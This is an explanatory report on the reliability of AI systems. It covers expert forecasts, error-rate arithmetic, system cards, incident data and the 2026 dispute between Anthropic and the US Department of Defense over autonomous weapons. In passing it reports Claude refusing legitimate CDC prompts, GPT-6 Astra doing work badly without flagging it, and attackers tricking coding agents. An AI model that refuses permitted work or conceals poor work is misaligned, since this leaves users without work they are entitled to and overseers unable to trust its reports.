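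Later evidence mostly supports the National Academies' finding S-3. Epic's updated sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds in Michigan and Atlanta, even after local training, which is the kind of inconsistency the committee described. The committee's account of language models is more out of date. It noted that they were effective at translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications, and by autumn 2026 they were also writing long formal proofs about real software. But these proofs cover conventional programs, so they don't meet the committee's call for better ways to verify neural networks.

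The majority in the AAAI survey has been right so far. In December 2024, according to AAAI, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered fewer than half of SimpleQA's questions correctly. By February 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 71%, but it still rarely declined to answer. In July, *AAAI presidential panel* (Smith, 2026) introduced a discussion of why preventing false outputs "remains AI's toughest problem". The discussion is weak confirmation, because two of its three speakers had sat on the original panel. The invented citations that courts keep finding are stronger evidence, because they come from ordinary use.

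The UN panel's report is five months old, but some of its figures are older. The panel warns that attackers tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts, a result from a 2025 study. In the September 2026 coding tests, Gray Swan's newest automated attacker succeeded far less often against Claude Fable 5.1 with a safeguard. The attacks and agents were different, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much agents have improved, but the 2025 result is a poor guide to current products.

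The panel plans shorter briefs on urgent subjects. The United Nations (2026) expects the panel's first comprehensive report in 2027, and the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says the next annual report will inform international talks in May of that year. The panel's demand that people test a system in the languages and places where they will use it is likely to stay relevant longer than its figures, because the demand doesn't depend on how well any particular model performs.

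## Why experts disagree, and how their judgement reaches decision-makers

Individual researchers often state their positions more sharply than committees do, because a committee has to find wording that all its members accept. Some researchers think machine learning will stay too unreliable for critical work unless developers change course, while others think it is already safer than people at certain jobs.

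### Reliability as a separate problem

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the computer scientists behind the Princeton measurements, expect unreliability to keep holding AI agents back unless developers work on it directly. *New Paper*, an essay they wrote with Rabanser to accompany the measurements, estimates that an agent acting alone in a high-stakes setting needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%. Errors would then be so rare that it would hardly matter whether anyone could predict them. The three don't think agents built on language models are on course to reach that accuracy.

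Rabanser and colleagues also explain how they could be wrong. If reliability keeps rising in a straight line, agents will be perfectly reliable in about three years. The researchers doubt this because they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. If getting from 90% to 99% takes two years, for example, getting from 99% to 99.999% would take another six, because it requires three more tenfold cuts. But equal difficulty is an assumption, and some weaknesses, such as agents' vulnerability to known prompt-injection attacks, have shrunk quickly.

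In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades. They predict that highly consequential uses will continue to spread slowly, because it is hard to test a complex model for every condition it may meet. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the team behind a well-known forecast of very fast progress called *AI 2027*, objects that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. One team member, a doctor, often types in a treatment plan and asks whether anything is missing.

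Both sides can be right, because hospitals may adopt AI slowly while their doctors adopt it quickly. A doctor who asks AI for a second opinion still makes the decision, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept lower reliability when somebody reviews the output. But this informal use weakens the idea that slow adoption protects patients, because it bypasses any testing the hospital would have done. The experiments on automation bias also show that doctors often fail to notice when advice is wrong.

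### Critics who want a different architecture

In *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World*, a report for the American think tank New Lines Institute, Carchidi (2026) objects that complex models come without performance guarantees. For Carchidi, a guarantee requires both accuracy and consistency, where consistency means that the same input always gives the same output. Carchidi wants the US government to coordinate $1.5 billion of research over five years into neuro-symbolic AI. This approach combines neural networks, which are good at recognising patterns, with symbolic programs, which follow explicit rules.

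Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued for such hybrids. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he describes a 2026 experiment at Tufts University in which robot-control models had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the task is to move a stack of pieces without putting a larger one on a smaller one. With three pieces, a hybrid succeeded 95% of the time and the best purely neural model 34%. With four pieces, which the models had not seen in training, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never finished.

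The puzzle suits a hybrid unusually well because its rules are exact and a symbolic planner can follow them. Nobody can write down such rules for recognising a cyclist in the rain, and a planner given a wrong description of the road will plan a wrong route. A 78% success rate is also far too low for critical work. Marcus accepts that hybrids won't solve every problem and that this one was built for a single purpose.

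The best evidence for hybrid systems comes from mathematics, where a neural network writes a proof and a symbolic program checks it. This supports Marcus and Carchidi on tasks with a precise definition of success. On other tasks, their demand for a guarantee may be too strict. Waymo's cars, for example, have no guarantee, but their measured injury rate is well below that of human drivers.

Marcus has softened slightly on whether things are improving. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he grants that there is an argument that they are, but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the money invested. Even if he is right, the technology could still be reliable enough for a particular hospital.

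### Researchers who expect scale and training to help

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), by Akshit Sinha and colleagues, argues that small gains in accuracy matter more than they seem to. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects a mistake, the longest task it can finish with success rate s has

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. At an accuracy of 99% per step, an agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the figure is 693. A test of single steps would show an improvement of less than one percentage point, although the agent can now handle tasks ten times as long.

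The same formula also supports the sceptics. If a task has to succeed 99% of the time, an agent with 99% accuracy per step can do only one step, and one with 99.9% accuracy can do ten. A developer can report a tenfold gain in the number of steps while the agent remains unfit for any long task that needs this reliability.

Real agents also depart from the formula. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after a mistake. Accuracy may have fallen partly because later steps were harder. Larger models tended to do better, but the correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of model size was only 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation in accuracy (0.36 squared).

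*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) suggests that ordinary training methods can also improve consistency. It tested agents trained on increasingly long records of work. Tripling the length raised successful attempts from 78 to 111, and tasks solved at least once from 24 to 29. With still longer records, successful attempts stayed at about 110 while tasks solved fell to 26, so the agent succeeded more often on each task it could solve, 4.2 times on average compared with 3.8. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that consistency is a separate goal.

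Some doctors argue that machines already outperform people at certain tasks and that delaying their use does harm. The neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin, writing in the *New York Times* in December 2025, compared Waymo's record to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment is working too well to withhold. Earlier that year, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed in the same newspaper that AI handle some routine cases alone, such as low-risk mammograms.

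Slotkin's comparison is persuasive about injuries, where the difference is large, but less so about deaths, because Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show a difference. It is also weaker because Waymo keeps changing its software, whereas a drug stays the same after its trial. The Swedish mammography trial supports only part of Rajpurkar and Topol's proposal, since a radiologist still read every image.

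### What evidence could settle

Much of the disagreement disappears once each expert specifies which task they mean. Slotkin is writing about driving in mapped cities, while Carchidi is mainly concerned with general-purpose models working without supervision. Measuring reliability on each task separately can settle such disputes.

Disputes are harder to settle when one side looks at average performance and the other looks at the worst case. A test of ordinary size can measure an average but can't rule out a very rare disaster, although a single disaster can be enough to refute a strong claim of safety. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three *AI 2027* authors, who expect much faster progress. They agree that a system can do a task well on average and still behave far worse in the worst case than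 any person would. For example, a human travel agent may book an inconvenient flight to Paris, but won't book one to London by accident. All five think AI may still be unfit for "high-assurance settings" in 2029, and none would give current AI autonomous control of critical systems.

Measurements can't settle whether to judge machine-learning systems against an absolute standard or against human performance. Carchidi compares machine learning with aircraft and nuclear technology, and Slotkin compares it with human drivers. They could agree on every crash statistic and still disagree about whether to allow self-driving cars, because that decision depends on how much risk the public should accept.

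Experts disagree most about how soon these failures will be fixed. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, thinks developers will plausibly fix them within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss one reason to expect delay. Developers of systems such as self-driving cars have to wait for failures in real use to learn from them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so future AI may also need much less experience.

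That reply is about learning a skill, and regulators also need proof that the skill is dependable. A machine that learned to drive in a day would still have to cover hundreds of millions of miles before anyone could measure its death rate. Repeated measurements could give an early indication of which forecast is right, and the two groups are working on suitable measures. If failure rates on a fixed set of tasks fell tenfold every year, for example, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to change their minds. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the slower forecast "unless and until" something like self-improving AI breaks the pattern.

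### What "reliably" means

Officials usually read these arguments in summaries, where one word can cover very different standards. Bengio and colleagues write in their opening list of key developments that AI agents can "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. The half-hour figure comes from METR's measurements and refers to an 80% success rate. They add in a later chapter that 80% is probably too low for autonomous use in many professional settings, but an official who reads only the opening pages won't see that.

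An 80% success rate means one failure in five. IEC 61508, the standard for safety equipment, allows at most about one failure in ten demands even at its lowest level. The comparison is rough, since writing code isn't a safety function, but an engineer who called such equipment reliable would mean something very different from an 80% success rate. Pan and colleagues would also ask what counts as a failure and under what conditions the figure holds.

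The word "some" makes the sentence defensible, because an agent may succeed every time on some half-hour tasks and never on others. But readers can't tell which tasks those are. The same report says medical AI isn't reliable enough for clinical use, so it applies a much stricter standard there without giving a number. Writing "completes about 80% of half-hour programming tasks" would have prevented the confusion.

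### System cards and single scores

Companies that buy AI rely partly on system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a model. These cards contain some of the best public evidence on particular failures. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. An airline would want a similar figure for ordinary work, such as the chance of at least one wrong refund in 15 identical requests, which the attack figure doesn't measure.

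OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows why absolute error rates matter. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, when it reasoned before answering, produced 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than the earlier model o3 on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. The rate fell from 22% to 4.8%, so about one response in 21 still contained a major error. This average doesn't show how often the model was wrong about drug doses or whether it sounded less certain when it was wrong, and a hospital would need to know both to decide which answers to check.

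Agents are often less well documented than the models inside them. Leon Staufer and colleagues examined 30 prominent agents for an index published in February 2026 and found agent-specific system cards for only four. For 25, the developer disclosed no internal safety results. A buyer may therefore learn a lot about the underlying model but very little about the tools and permissions the seller added. Cards also go out of date. About two months after publishing GPT-6 Astra's card, OpenAI reported that the model had done some work badly without flagging it.

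A single benchmark score leaves out even more. Rabanser and colleagues compare running a benchmark once to testing a car once in perfect weather. Narayanan adds that the public tends to read rising scores as a sign that agents will soon take everyone's jobs. Many researchers share the concern about public understanding. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the AAAI report, Brooks reports a survey in which only 36% of respondents, about 170 people, chose to answer the questions on this topic. Of those who did, 79% disagreed that the current perception of AI matches reality.

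### Incident reports without a count of uses

Engineers can learn what can go wrong from reports of AI failures, but they can't calculate a failure rate unless somebody also records how often people used the system. Waymo, for example, reported more disengagements than Zoox in California but had far fewer per mile.

It is hard to tell from counts of reported incidents whether AI is becoming less safe. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, gained 233 incidents in 2024, about 56% more than in 2023. But ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripled between November 2023 and December 2024, from 100 million to 300 million. If AI use as a whole grew that much, incidents per user fell by nearly half. Even that estimate is doubtful as a measure of safety, because many of the incidents involve people misusing AI, for example to make fake videos, and nobody knows what share of failures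 reaches the database.

Pan and colleagues use incident reports to classify causes but won't calculate rates from them. They want registries to publish how many systems are in use and how many hours they work or tool calls they make, much as robotaxi companies can report miles driven. Companies may resist because usage figures are commercially sensitive, but a regulator could keep those figures confidential and publish only the rates.

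### What users see

People who ask a chatbot about their health rarely read a system card, so they depend on the answer itself for any warning. Sonali Sharma and colleagues reported in 2025 that medical disclaimers, such as a reminder that the model is not a doctor, had almost disappeared. They tested models released over several years on 500 health questions and 1,500 medical images. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers to the questions in 2022 and about 1% in 2025. For the images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

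Newer models are more accurate, so fewer answers need a warning, but they still make errors. Restoring the old disclaimers might not help much, because users can't tell which answers to doubt when every answer has a warning.

Warnings seem more useful when they express doubt about a particular answer. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with them less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

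Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people overestimated how often language models were right, and that longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the model's accuracy better when the researchers changed the wording to match its internal confidence. This works only if the internal confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and for unfamiliar questions it often isn't.

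### Better ways to report reliability

Rabanser and colleagues want developers to publish a reliability profile, like those on the Princeton dashboard, alongside accuracy. They also suggest that companies build tests for their own work and set minimum scores an agent must reach before it leaves the test environment. Pan and colleagues propose a reliability case, similar to a safety case, that lists the changes that would make its evidence out of date, so a buyer could see when new tests are due.

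Simpler ratings have supporters too. Carchidi asks a US standards body to consider "autonomy readiness levels" for systems that act alone, and in the AAAI survey 61% of those who answered favoured an annual rating of how mature AI is for various tasks. Officials would find one rating per task easier to use than twelve separate scores. But it could hide the difference between an agent that fails on known requests and one that fails at random, so officials would also need to see the profile behind it.

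Medicine has gone further in giving users such information. In 2020 Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University published a one-page "Model Facts" label for a sepsis model, listing the model's accuracy, intended use and warnings about when not to use it. From January 2025, US rules required makers of certified health-record software to give hospitals 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supplied. In December 2025 the responsible agency proposed dropping the requirement as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation.

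Experiments with other medical information show that format can change decisions. In 2009 Lisa Schwartz and colleagues tested a "drug facts box", a short table of a drug's benefits and side effects. Of the people who saw it, 68% chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31% of those who saw ordinary advertising. In a 1998 study by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, 48 doctors interpreted test results correctly 10% of the time when given probabilities and 46% of the time when given counts of patients. A label for Epic's original sepsis model could present its results at Michigan as counts. The model missed 67 of every 100 patients with sepsis, and 88 of every 100 alerts were false.

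## The 2026 dispute over reliability and autonomous weapons

A developer that considers its model too unreliable for a task can warn customers or forbid that use in its contracts. Anthropic's contracts for US military work forbade using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War, demanded that the company drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and the dispute was still in court in November.

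### From contract talks to a ban

The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic that its concerns were understandable, then gave it three days to agree.

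Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he gave a different reason for each of the two restrictions. He objected to mass surveillance of Americans because it was incompatible with democratic values, which better software wouldn't change. He objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no person involved, mainly because frontier AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He accepted partially autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to help the Department make the technology more reliable, but the Department had not accepted.

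The Department denied wanting either use. NOTUS's *Anthropic Rejects the Pentagon’s Demand That It Remove AI Safeguards* quotes the Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, who said it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The Department wanted access for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. The two sides were therefore arguing about who could rule out such a weapon, and neither had publicly proposed building one with Claude.

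On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar military contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The formal designation followed on 3 March.

### The Department's reasons

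Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set out the Department's case in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto" by insisting on limits stricter than the law. He argued that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that it had become increasingly hostile in the press. He also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog report on a later ruling, says Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding. Press reports linked the operation to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

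These worries are also about reliability, but that of the supplier. A commander who builds a plan around a model needs it to work when the plan is carried out, and a refusal at the wrong moment could get people killed. Claude had already refused legitimate government work in 2025, when the commercial version rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

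The evidence that Anthropic could interfere during an operation was weak. The company showed that it can't see, change or shut down a model once the Department has installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. Michael also emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with the memo.

The worry about future versions is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic shapes each new model through training. The Department tests every version before using it, and testers could find a refusal they thought to look for, but they couldn't rule out a rare one. The same is true of any developer's model, however, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

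### What Anthropic offered as evidence

Amodei told the Department by email that the restrictions came from Anthropic's knowledge of Claude's "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The company cited its training and testing of the model. Neither the public statement nor the court's summary of the emails gives a failure rate, a test of target selection or the score Claude would have needed. Anthropic's claim is plausible, since language models and agents still fail in ways that are hard to predict, but outsiders can't check it. The Department couldn't tell what result would have resolved the objection.

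A simple example suggests how strict a suitable test would have to be. Suppose a drone passes 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which belong to the enemy, and its software recognises 99% of the enemy vehicles. If f is the share of the 990 civilian vehicles that it mistakes for targets, then

share of attacks that hit civilians = 990f / (990f + 9.9)

With f at 1%, half of the attacks hit civilians, although the software classifies 99% of vehicles correctly. For only one attack in 100 to hit civilians, f has to be about one in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take a test on about 30,000 civilian vehicles, in conditions like those of the war, without a single mistake. The enemy would also try to make the test unrepresentative, for example by disguising its vehicles.

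Even a good score might not have satisfied Anthropic, because Amodei also wanted oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", and he didn't define those either.

Amodei's objection was to the systems of February 2026, so it could stop applying as models improve, but he didn't say what would make him withdraw it. Newer models are more reliable in some ways, but the tests that show this cover coding, computer use and airline bookings, so they can't establish whether a model is fit to choose targets.

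Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, argues that attention to companies' red lines distracts from a larger problem, which is that generative AI is inaccurate in military use generally. Khlaaf says such systems are often only 50% accurate, but that figure means little unless the task is specified. The broader point is sound, because Anthropic allowed Claude to be used for intelligence analysis and operational planning, where an error could also contribute to a wrongful attack, even if a person gives the order.

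### Cummings's argument for a ban

Missy Cummings, the robotics researcher and former Navy fighter pilot who questioned Waymo's reliance on remote staff, goes further than Amodei. In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), she argues that generative AI should have no part in controlling or guiding a weapon, even as an aid to a human operator.

The first reason is inaccuracy. Cummings cites studies in which GPT-4 planned successfully in about 12% of attempts and found a correct route in 10.3%, or 14.7% with a visual aid. The second is inconsistency, meaning the same input can produce different outputs.

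Cummings argues that war makes both problems worse because it demands judgement when information is missing or false. The argument distinguishes four levels of reasoning. A drone needs skills to stay level and rules to stay inside its assigned area, and current drones manage both. It would need knowledge to handle a situation that no rule covers, and expertise when there is no obvious solution. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, American forces bombed a plant with a sign in English labelling it a baby milk factory. The United States said it was a biological weapons facility, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Whoever decided to bomb it had to consider what it had produced before and whether the sign was a trick. Cummings doesn't think human supervision would solve the problem, because weapons act too fast and a stream of false information would overload the operators,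 encouraging automation bias.

The accuracy figures are badly out of date, since GPT-4 dates from 2023. Cummings's claim that neural networks give a different output every time they run is also too strong. A trained image classifier will normally give the same answer to the same image. Language models vary largely because their software picks words partly at random, and developers can reduce that randomness. But even perfect repeatability in a laboratory would be little assurance of reliability in the field, because inputs on a battlefield never repeat exactly and many agents still do worse when someone rewords a request.

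Cummings (2026) also reports, in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, that half of self-driving cars' crashes in California in 2023 probably happened because the car braked for something that wasn't there and another vehicle hit it from behind. Among human drivers, about 30% of crashes involve being hit from behind. But a share of crashes is a poor measure of danger. In the insurers' data on Waymo, being hit from behind made up 20% of Waymo's crashes and 11% of human drivers' crashes, yet it was no more common per mile for Waymo than for human drivers.

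The most convincing argument for the ban is the lack of testing. Military drones went through 30 years of research and development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI has had no comparable period of military testing. Cummings would lift the ban once researchers can predict when hallucinations are likely and developers can test systems on physical ranges under controlled conditions. These requirements are more specific than Amodei's, but neither set includes a failure rate. Cummings doesn't want to ban all AI from weapons and notes that most of the AI in them today follows written rules.

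### The case for automated weapons

Supporters of autonomous weapons reply that people under stress are unreliable too. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, while the Aegis combat system correctly recorded that it was climbing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, partly because machines feel no fear or anger.

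Narrow automated defences have also been in service for decades. The Phalanx naval gun, which the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without a person approving each shot, because a person would often be too slow. cep's *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* describes rapid growth in cheap autonomous missiles and drones. It also describes Maven, an American system that helps operators identify targets and then routes proposed strikes through the chain of command.

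But a consistent machine also repeats its mistakes. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the operators had little time to question the classification.

The record therefore supports automation where few other objects resemble the target, as with a missile approaching a ship at high speed. It doesn't address Amodei's objection to frontier models choosing targets in general, because a good record for Phalanx would not be evidence about the reliability of a model such as Claude.

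### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it reissued in January 2023. Schieman, in the journal *Existenz*, quotes its definition of an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive allows such weapons, but their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every attack, so that judgement might consist of deciding where to switch a weapon on and for how long.

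Developers have to verify the hardware and software and test the weapon in realistic conditions, including against an enemy that adapts. The tests must show that the weapon works as expected and stays within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't stay within those limits, it must break off the attack or request input from an operator. Testers must repeat the evaluation after changes to the system, including changes that result from machine learning.

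Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Some supervised defences of ships and bases are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum failure rate, so much depends on what those officials consider adequate. Michael, as under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials whose approval is needed before development.

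The directive also helps explain why both sides cared so much about a contract clause. The Department can rewrite the directive without asking anyone outside the executive branch, and a contract allowing "all lawful uses" would then cover whatever the new version allowed. A contractual ban would remain in force until Anthropic agreed to change it.

### Two courts, two statutes

The Department had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures that month and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law at issue there concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin held that openly insisting on contract terms is neither sabotage nor subversion. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by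 punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. But she stressed that the Department may choose any AI supplier it likes.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a broader law from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, in an order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It concluded that the Department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might do this to Claude, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law is aimed at deception and doesn't reach a contractor that enforces its restrictions honestly and openly.

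On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can bar the use of Claude in defence work.

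The judges had to decide whether the government had acted lawfully towards a supplier. They could do that without examining test results, so neither ruling settled whether Claude could operate a weapon reliably.

### Who decides that a system is reliable enough

Anthropic knows how it trained Claude and has studied how the model fails, but it can't see the Department's prompts or the conditions in which soldiers use the answers. It also has a commercial interest in its reputation for caution. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in the Washington case, says that a supplier can't expect to keep a "private veto" over lawful operations and that the people most accountable to the public should set the terms of war. This is a good argument about how much risk to accept, which is partly a political choice, but officials can learn the failure rate only by measuring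 it.

The Department is better placed to make that measurement, because it knows the missions and can test models on them. But it would be judging a weapon it wants to use. Cummings also reports that the US government has sharply cut the workforce that tests and evaluates AI. The FAA, rather than the manufacturer or the airline, decides whether a new airliner is safe enough to certify, but no outside regulator has that role for American weapons.

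Congress could create one or write limits into law. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation wants it to build on a proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin, so that neither the Pentagon nor Silicon Valley sets the limits alone. International agreement looks less likely. According to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, more than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a set of principles for military AI in 2024, but only 35 of 85 countries signed the agreement meant to put such principles into practice.

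The September ruling may also make developers less willing to restrict uses they consider unsafe. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and warns of uncertainty for contractors. Henderson, dissenting, similarly argued that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The majority replied that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and that the company's advocacy on AI safety remained protected speech. On that reasoning, a developer can still publish poor test results, but it risks exclusion if it insists on a contractual limit because of them.

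A developer's refusal also has little effect if the customer can use another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Department had many others, none of which had raised these concerns. If one of them provides a model that picks the wrong target as often as Anthropic's would, the refusal will not have made the weapon any safer.
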